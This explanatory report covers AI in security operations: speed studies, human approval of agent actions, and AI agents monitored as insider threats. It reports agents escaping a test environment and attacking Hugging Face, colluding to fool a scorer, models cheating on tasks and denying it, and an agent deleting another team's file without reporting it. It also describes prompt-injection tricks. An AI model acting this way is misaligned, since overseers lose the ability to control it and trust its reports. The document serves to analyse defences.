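Several studies have tried to measure the effect. *ContextBuddy* (2025) timed people classifying alerts with and without AI guidance. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), analysts worked through simulated investigations. The alliance is a non-profit, but it produced the study with Dropzone AI, which sells the product tested. Microsoft has studied its own products twice. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) looked at organisations that had adopted its Security Copilot, and *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*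 (Bono, 2025) reported a randomised trial with 167 analysts.

| Study | Reported result | Times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| *ContextBuddy* | 142 seconds per alert instead of 187 | 1.3 |
| Bono, Grana and Xu | 30% less time to resolve an incident (not a controlled study) | 1.4 |
| Banstola and colleagues | 30–50% of time saved by the heaviest users (not a controlled study) | 1.4–2 |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 45–61% faster, taken here as time saved | 1.8–2.6 |
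| Bono | malicious emails found per minute of an analyst's time | 3.1–6.5 |

Only the phishing trial found a gain that reaches Wilson's range, and it tested a narrower task than an investigation. Analysts sorted emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious, most of which were harmless. About 83% of the gain came from skipping the emails the agent had judged harmless. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts but still checked the whole queue were only 11% faster than analysts without the agent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

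So I think three to five times is possible for some customers, but it is more than anyone has measured for full investigations that a person still checks. Exabeam published a much higher figure in October 2026. Its own security team reported that a typical case took a person five hours to triage and its AI about 10 minutes, according to *Exabeam adds AI tools for agentic security operations* (Lagonsin, 2026). That is 30 times as fast, but it leaves out any time an analyst spends checking the AI's result.

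### From in the loop to on the loop

A system with a human in the loop waits for a person to approve each action, while one with a human on the loop acts by itself as a person supervises and can step in. If an agent suspects at 3 a.m. that someone has stolen an employee's password, the first system leaves the account open until an analyst approves locking it. The second locks the account immediately, and the analyst can reverse the decision.

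In his 2024 slides, as part of his advice on excessive agency, Wilson called for human approval of health and safety decisions, financial decisions, and irreversible actions. In the ITSPmagazine interview a year later, he said a SOC would still need a human in the loop before it turned off the chief executive's laptop. That is stricter than his 2024 list, because turning off a laptop is easily reversed.

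By September 2025 Wilson had begun to doubt that tired human approvers offered much protection. He told his Las Vegas audience that they all ran their coding agents with the permission checks switched off. He also warned, without giving an example, that attackers were starting to flood approvers with requests, because people need sleep and will fail before the agents do.

*Leading the Human-AI Revolution* (Johnson, 2025), a guidance paper that Wilson wrote with four others, came out the same month. It sorts systems by their risk and by how much freedom the AI has, to help managers decide when a person must intervene. Its case studies include self-driving vehicles, military drones and factory robots. Some of those systems have to react before a person could intervene, which makes the case for supervision easier than it is in a SOC.

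In Milburn (2026), *AI tools to digital employees*, Wilson rejected human in the loop as a general model. He argued that approvers end up clicking through decisions and that their attention fades until they are the weakest link. Requiring approval for everything also removes the speed that was the reason for using agents.

The phishing trial only partly supports his view. Bono planted some wrong verdicts to see whether analysts would catch them. When the agent wrongly labeled a malicious email harmless, analysts who could see its verdict missed the mistake 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts without the agent. When it wrongly labeled an email malicious, the two groups were about equally likely to get it wrong. People seem to relax when an AI tells them that nothing is wrong, and a supervisor on the loop could make the same mistake.

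### The dispute over autonomous SOCs

Wilson told Milburn that companies should build "high-performance human agent teams, not autonomous SOCs". He said LLM agents handle language and uncertainty well but are bad at maths and at repeating a task the same way every time. People are better at judging intent, and sometimes the right move is to phone someone and ask. This was also Exabeam's official position. Five days earlier, the company's Moe Ibrahim had called the autonomous SOC a dangerous illusion in *The autonomous SOC* (2026).

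Wilson had sounded bolder a year before, when he announced the Sapio survey in April 2025 and praised agentic AI because "it doesn't wait for instructions, it takes action". In the same survey, only 10% of analysts trusted AI to act on its own. The two positions are compatible if the AI investigates freely and a person decides on the response. Exabeam described the "Agentic SOC" it was selling by October 2026 in roughly this way.

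Other vendors now sell automated response as well. Blackpoint Cyber offers an agent that automatically contains attacks on Microsoft 365 and Google accounts when it detects a threat with high confidence, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026). In a sponsored article, Help Net Security's *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act* (2026), Aqsa Taylor of Exaforce argues more generally for letting AI act. Her customers start with an AI that recommends actions for an analyst to approve. Once it has a good record on a type of alert, they let it act alone within limits they set. She says one customer cut its average investigation time by 95%, though the figure comes from Exaforce, which sells the product.

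False alarms are the best reason for caution. *SIR-Bench* (2026) reports that an AI investigator caught 97.1% of 475 real attacks, while human analysts typically catch 85–90%. But the investigator also treated 85 of 319 harmless cases as attacks. If it had locked an account each time, more than a quarter of the harmless cases would have left an innocent person unable to work. Human analysts make this mistake about as often, but they can call the account's owner first. Acting only on high-confidence cases, as Blackpoint does, should reduce the damage if the confidence scores are reliable.

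Wilson and these vendors agree more than their slogans suggest. He told SecureW2 that Exabeam had spent 18 months gradually expanding what its agents may do, which is much like the process Taylor describes. He objects to building an agent to run the whole SOC and letting it act freely, but neither Exaforce nor Blackpoint proposes that. His own move to human on the loop also allows an agent to act before anyone approves. The remaining question is which actions are safe enough, and his 2024 test of whether somebody can undo them is still a good place to start. The test also needs to cover decisions to do nothing. Microsoft's phishing agent already closes emails it judges harmless without showing them to an analyst, and if one of them was an attack, reopening it a week later may be too late.

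## The 2026 RSA Conference talk on AI agents as insider threats

Wilson returned to the RSA Conference in March 2026 with a talk called "The Insider Isn't Human". An insider threat is a danger from someone who already has legitimate access to an organisation's systems, such as an employee or a contractor. Wilson argued that AI agents are now insider threats too, and that companies should monitor them much as they monitor their staff.

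The public descriptions of the talk are short. RSAC's *The Insider Isn't Human* (2026) offers security leaders a framework for extending their insider-threat programmes to agents. The page for a webinar of the same name, Exabeam's *Securing AI Agents as the Newest Insider Threat*, lists the topics: how the threat has changed, why guardrails fall short, how to analyse agents' behaviour, and why identity and logging matter. Neither covers Wilson's examples or evidence, or how he would score risk or answer objections. Stastny and Häufel (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agents Are Fueling the Insider Risk*, cover similar topics for Exabeam's sales team and reuse the Copilot and Slack attacks from Wilson's 2025 talk, but his 2026 slides may have differed from theirs.

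### Why an agent might count as an insider

Wilson had made the basic argument to Watson in September 2025. Companies once relied on keeping people out, he said, but staff no longer work only from the office and the servers are often in someone else's data centre. Agents are a new kind of user on the inside, with their own identities, credentials and tools. In April 2026 he told Milburn that agents now run in loops 24 hours a day, unlike chatbots, which wait for a question. He would onboard each one like a new employee, give it an identity and access to "only the applications that they need", and then treat it as a potential insider threat.

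A hijacked agent, like any confused deputy, uses its own credentials and usual tools. Its activity "will often look legitimate", Wilson said in SiliconANGLE's *Exabeam expands Agent Behavior Analytics to secure AI agents* (2026), and guardrails don't address that. Stastny and Häufel point out that attackers can disguise instructions as emojis, invisible characters or foreign text. Attackers can also spread an attack over many small steps. If a hijacked agent copies ten customer records a day for a month, a filter that checks one message at a time may never detect it.

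The talk's description also calls insiders the top security risk. Exabeam supports this with opinion surveys. In 2025, 64% of respondents worried more about insiders than about outside attackers, according to Channel Post MEA's *Exabeam Extends Insider Threat Detection To AI Agents With Google Cloud*. A year later, Lagonsin (2026), in *AI agents now seen as biggest insider risk, Exabeam*, reported that 48% of security leaders ranked AI agents first, while 24% chose malicious or compromised human insiders. The two surveys may have reached different kinds of people, but a fall from 64% to 24% suggests the ranking depends heavily on which answers the survey offers.

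*Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the results of a survey of 600 CISOs by the security company Trellix. On average, careless staff accounted for 43% of insider incidents, deliberate abuse for 29%, and AI systems for 28%. By the CISOs' own count, people still cause most insider incidents, but AI systems already cause about as many as malicious staff do. The survey doesn't show how many of the incidents were serious.

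### Malfunctioning, misaligned and subverted agents

Security teams usually sort human insiders into malicious, negligent and compromised. Wilson's types for agents are malfunctioning, misaligned and subverted. Exabeam doesn't match the two lists item by item, but they pair up naturally by meaning:

| Human insider | AI agent |
|---|---|
| Negligent: makes a careless mistake | Malfunctioning: makes an error while trying to do its job |
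| Malicious: harms the employer on purpose | Misaligned: pursues a goal its owner did not intend |
| Compromised: an outsider controls the person's account | Subverted: an attacker controls the agent, for example by prompt injection |

At another session of the same conference, Marshall Heilman, chief executive of the monitoring company DTEX, described what looks like a malfunction. According to DTEX's *What RSAC 2026 Revealed About AI Agent Security and Enterprise Risk* (2026), an agent collected sensitive financial information for an executive, saved it to a folder anyone could open, and emailed it. The Copilot attack from Wilson's earlier talk is a case of subversion.

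Malicious insiders and misaligned agents are the loosest match, because an agent can cause harm without intending to, for example by taking a forbidden shortcut. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. Pogorelec adds that the test ran with reduced safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute found that all five models it tested cheated on cyber tasks and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

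Some incidents don't fit any of the three types. In *Rogue Agents*, an Exabeam podcast (Moore, 2026), former FBI operative Eric O'Neill described an executive whose casual question to an agent exposed a list of coming layoffs and led to lawsuits. The agent may have answered as it should have, but it used a file it should never have had access to. "Excessive agency", a term from Wilson's own 2023 list, describes this problem better.

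### How agent behavior analytics works

Exabeam uses the term "agent behavior analytics" for applying UEBA to AI agents, such as one that pays a company's suppliers' invoices. UEBA learns what is normal and flags departures from it.

1. Identity. The agent gets its own account, and the log also names the employee it is working for. If it borrowed an accountant's login, nobody could tell which of them had opened a file.
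2. Logging. The company sends records from the model, its tools and its guardrails to the SIEM.
3. Baseline. Software learns the agent's usual pattern. SiliconANGLE lists what Exabeam tracks: the number of requests, tokens used, tools called, web sessions and outbound activity. The invoice agent reads about 40 invoices a day and uses only the accounting system.
4. Deviation. One night the agent opens the payroll file and sends data to an unfamiliar address. The hour means nothing, because it works every night, but the file and the address are both new.
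5. Risk score. The software gives points for each oddity and opens a case when the total is high enough. The payroll file might add 30 points and the new address 40, with a threshold of 60, so neither would trigger a case alone.

Those point values are as invented as the company. Exabeam's announcements of the product leave out how it sets the real ones.

The method's biggest practical problem is false alarms. Suppose the company runs 10,000 agent sessions a day and attackers hijack 5 of them. Its detector catches 95% of the hijacked sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the normal ones. On average, analysts receive 4.75 real alerts (5 × 0.95) and about 100 false ones (9,995 × 0.01) each day. At ten minutes per alert, they need more than 17 hours to check them all.

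Catching more of the attacks would hardly help, since a detector that found all five would still raise 100 false alarms. To make half the alerts real, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.05%, so it makes sense to combine signs into a score. If the software required two independent signs, each with the same error rates, it would still catch about 4.5 of the hijacks and raise only one false alarm. But real signs aren't independent. When an accountant gives the agent a legitimate new task, the agent may well need a new file and a new address at the same time.

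Recent alert data looks much worse than the example. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) analyses about 73,000 alerts that AI tools and agents set off at a range of companies. Noise made up 94.1% of them, and only 0.02%, or about 15, were real attacks. Many of the alerts came from coding agents whose ordinary work resembles the early stages of a break-in. Wilson could fairly say that a baseline for each agent would remove much of this noise. But another 5.8%, or about 4,200 alerts, pointed to genuine weaknesses, such as a coding agent running with its permission checks switched off. A company can find those weaknesses without a baseline by inspecting the agent's settings.

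### Is an agent enough like an employee?

Many others in the industry make Wilson's comparison. Sean Joyce of the consultancy PwC told the DTEX panel that an agent is "100% insider", and a privileged one. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Agents as Both Third-Party Risk and Insider Threat* adds that an internal agent can also behave like an outside supplier, moving between systems that the company thought were separate. Most of them sell security products or advice. An exception is Mrityunjay Gautam, the security chief of the grocery delivery company Instacart, who wants companies to treat agents as "thinking entities" (Rasmussen, 2026, *AI agents are the new insider threat*). In the Trellix survey, 78% of CISOs already counted agents as insiders.

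Sources agree less on whether the method is new. Exabeam's slides call it a new field. In *The Insider Threat That Doesn’t Sleep*, written for Exabeam's competitor Splunk, Sharad says there is "no new discipline to invent" because security teams already know how to set baselines and lack only good data from agents. Wilson argues for the method because it already works on people, so Sharad's description fits it better.

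The most obvious objection is that agents don't have stable habits. People keep regular hours and use the same few applications, but an agent may use dozens of services within seconds, and a model update can change every agent built on that model overnight. Wilson told Milburn that LLM agents are bad at repeatability. That would make it hard to establish a baseline for their behavior. Sharad warns that judging agents by human standards could produce many false alarms.

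Exabeam's Findlay Whitelaw accepts much of this in TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*. She proposes a separate baseline for each agent and a check on whether its actions fit its objective. This is reasonable for an agent with a narrow job, because the invoice agent may word its emails differently every day and still use the same accounting system. After a model update, the company could test the agent on old tasks and then let the software learn a new baseline. Attacks would be harder to spot while it did so, and the software might learn to treat one as normal.

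Agents also lack the motives that help companies understand human insiders, such as debts or a grudge, and they don't have the fear of dismissal that keeps many people honest. Wilson can reply that behaviour analytics never depended on knowing people's motives. An agent's purpose is also easier to check than a person's, since somebody at the company wrote it down. Monitoring agents should raise fewer privacy problems, because an agent has no private life, although its logs do contain employees' requests. In the Trellix survey, privacy, legal and compliance limits were the most common barrier to detecting insider incidents.

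Wilson has a harder time answering the objection that a company can restrict an agent by design. Employees need fairly broad access because their work varies, but a developer can build an invoice agent that has no connection to payroll. The company doesn't need to monitor for actions the agent can't take, which avoids false alarms about them. Wilson agrees that agents should have only the access they need. His best reply is that restrictions don't distinguish good uses of a necessary permission from bad ones. The invoice agent must be able to pay suppliers, and an attacker might get it to pay the wrong one.

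Monitoring is useful for the risk that remains after a company has set sensible limits, but many companies haven't set them yet. Palo Alto Networks says that only one in ten organisations has risk registries and dynamic authorisation, which adjusts an agent's permissions as circumstances change. DTEX (2026) reports that 60% can't shut down an agent that misbehaves and 55% can't isolate AI systems from the rest of their networks. A company that can't stop its agents would benefit more from a working off switch than from a risk score, because an alert is of little use if nobody can act on it.

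### The Binance theft

In October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by using one of the exchange's own AI tools. Constantin (2026) gives the timeline in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*. In June an engineer downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance found the infection and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September they offered another engineer a fake job and sent him a coding test containing malware. On 20 October they used his computer and the internal AI tool to take over the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script, and within four minutes they had emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP.

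Ori Segal, who runs a security company, said the Binance hack was new because the victim had AI, not because the attacker did. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he said the other steps, including the abuse of an overly broad deployment permission, didn't require a model.

The theft supports Wilson's advice to treat internal AI tools as potential insider threats. It is less clear whether the tool was a subverted agent. The attackers may have fooled it with hidden instructions, or they may have used it as the engineer would, in which case the compromised insider was a person. Either way, they had to act through the tool on 20 October, and an alert that day would have given Binance nine days to respond. The CISOs in the Trellix survey said they typically need about 15 hours to detect and deal with an insider incident. On 29 October, four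 minutes would have been too short for any analyst to respond. By then, only a hard limit, such as a withdrawal cap or narrower permissions, was likely to save the money. Even an early alert might not have been enough, because Binance had caught the June infection and the attackers still got in.

### Gray Swan's cheating rates

*Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks when no attacker is involved. It gives the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case from Faisal, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

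| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These results make Wilson's misaligned type look like a common problem. If agents cheated in 4.1% of the 10,000 sessions in the earlier example, that would be 410 sessions, compared with 5 hijacked ones. The real figure could be very different, because Gray Swan chose the scenarios and the results are uncertain (for Opus 5.5, the plausible range is 1.2% to 7.8%). Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself.

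The figures also show a weakness in baselines. Software that learns what is normal for an agent will detect a change in the agent's behavior, but if the agent already cheats in half its sessions, the software will treat cheating as normal. A company would do better to find out how often an agent cheats before deploying it, and choosing a different model could cut the rate far more than monitoring could.

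### What Exabeam was selling

In June 2026, Exabeam released Agent Behavior Verification, which helps companies check an agent's security and governance before deployment. It also published an open-source framework called Praxen, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Exabeam Introduces Agent Behavior Verification to Strengthen AI Agent Security Before Deployment* (2026). The new product fills a gap in the argument for monitoring, and Exabeam can now sell products both for checking agents before deployment and for monitoring them afterward.

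Wilson's public statements have closely followed Exabeam's releases. In September 2025 he told Watson that agents were "the new insider threats" and described a forthcoming integration that feeds Exabeam's software records from Google's workplace agents and from Model Armor, a Google guardrail. In SiliconANGLE's *Exabeam targets AI agent risk with connected, AI-driven security workflows* (January 2026), he criticised "brittle guardrails", though Exabeam evidently still finds guardrails useful as a source of data, and said Exabeam was the first to apply UEBA to agents. On 1 April, about a week after the conference, Exabeam extended its monitoring to ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini. The new version also checks agents against the list of agentic risks from OWASP's project, which Wilson founded. Contrast had been even quicker with its prompt-injection feature in 2023.

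The commercial interest may help explain which part of the problem Wilson emphasises. His 2024 checklist put limiting what the model can do first and monitoring last, but his 2026 talk centred on monitoring. Agents had become much more common by then, which is a good reason to watch them more closely, but Exabeam sells monitoring and would also want its chief product officer to make that case. The timing doesn't make him wrong. Gautam makes the same comparison without Exabeam's products to sell, and the invoice agent would need monitoring whoever supplied the software.

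Commercial interest is a better reason to doubt claims about how well the product works. SiliconANGLE's reports on the January and April releases include neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate, which a buyer would need to repeat the 10,000-session calculation for their own company.
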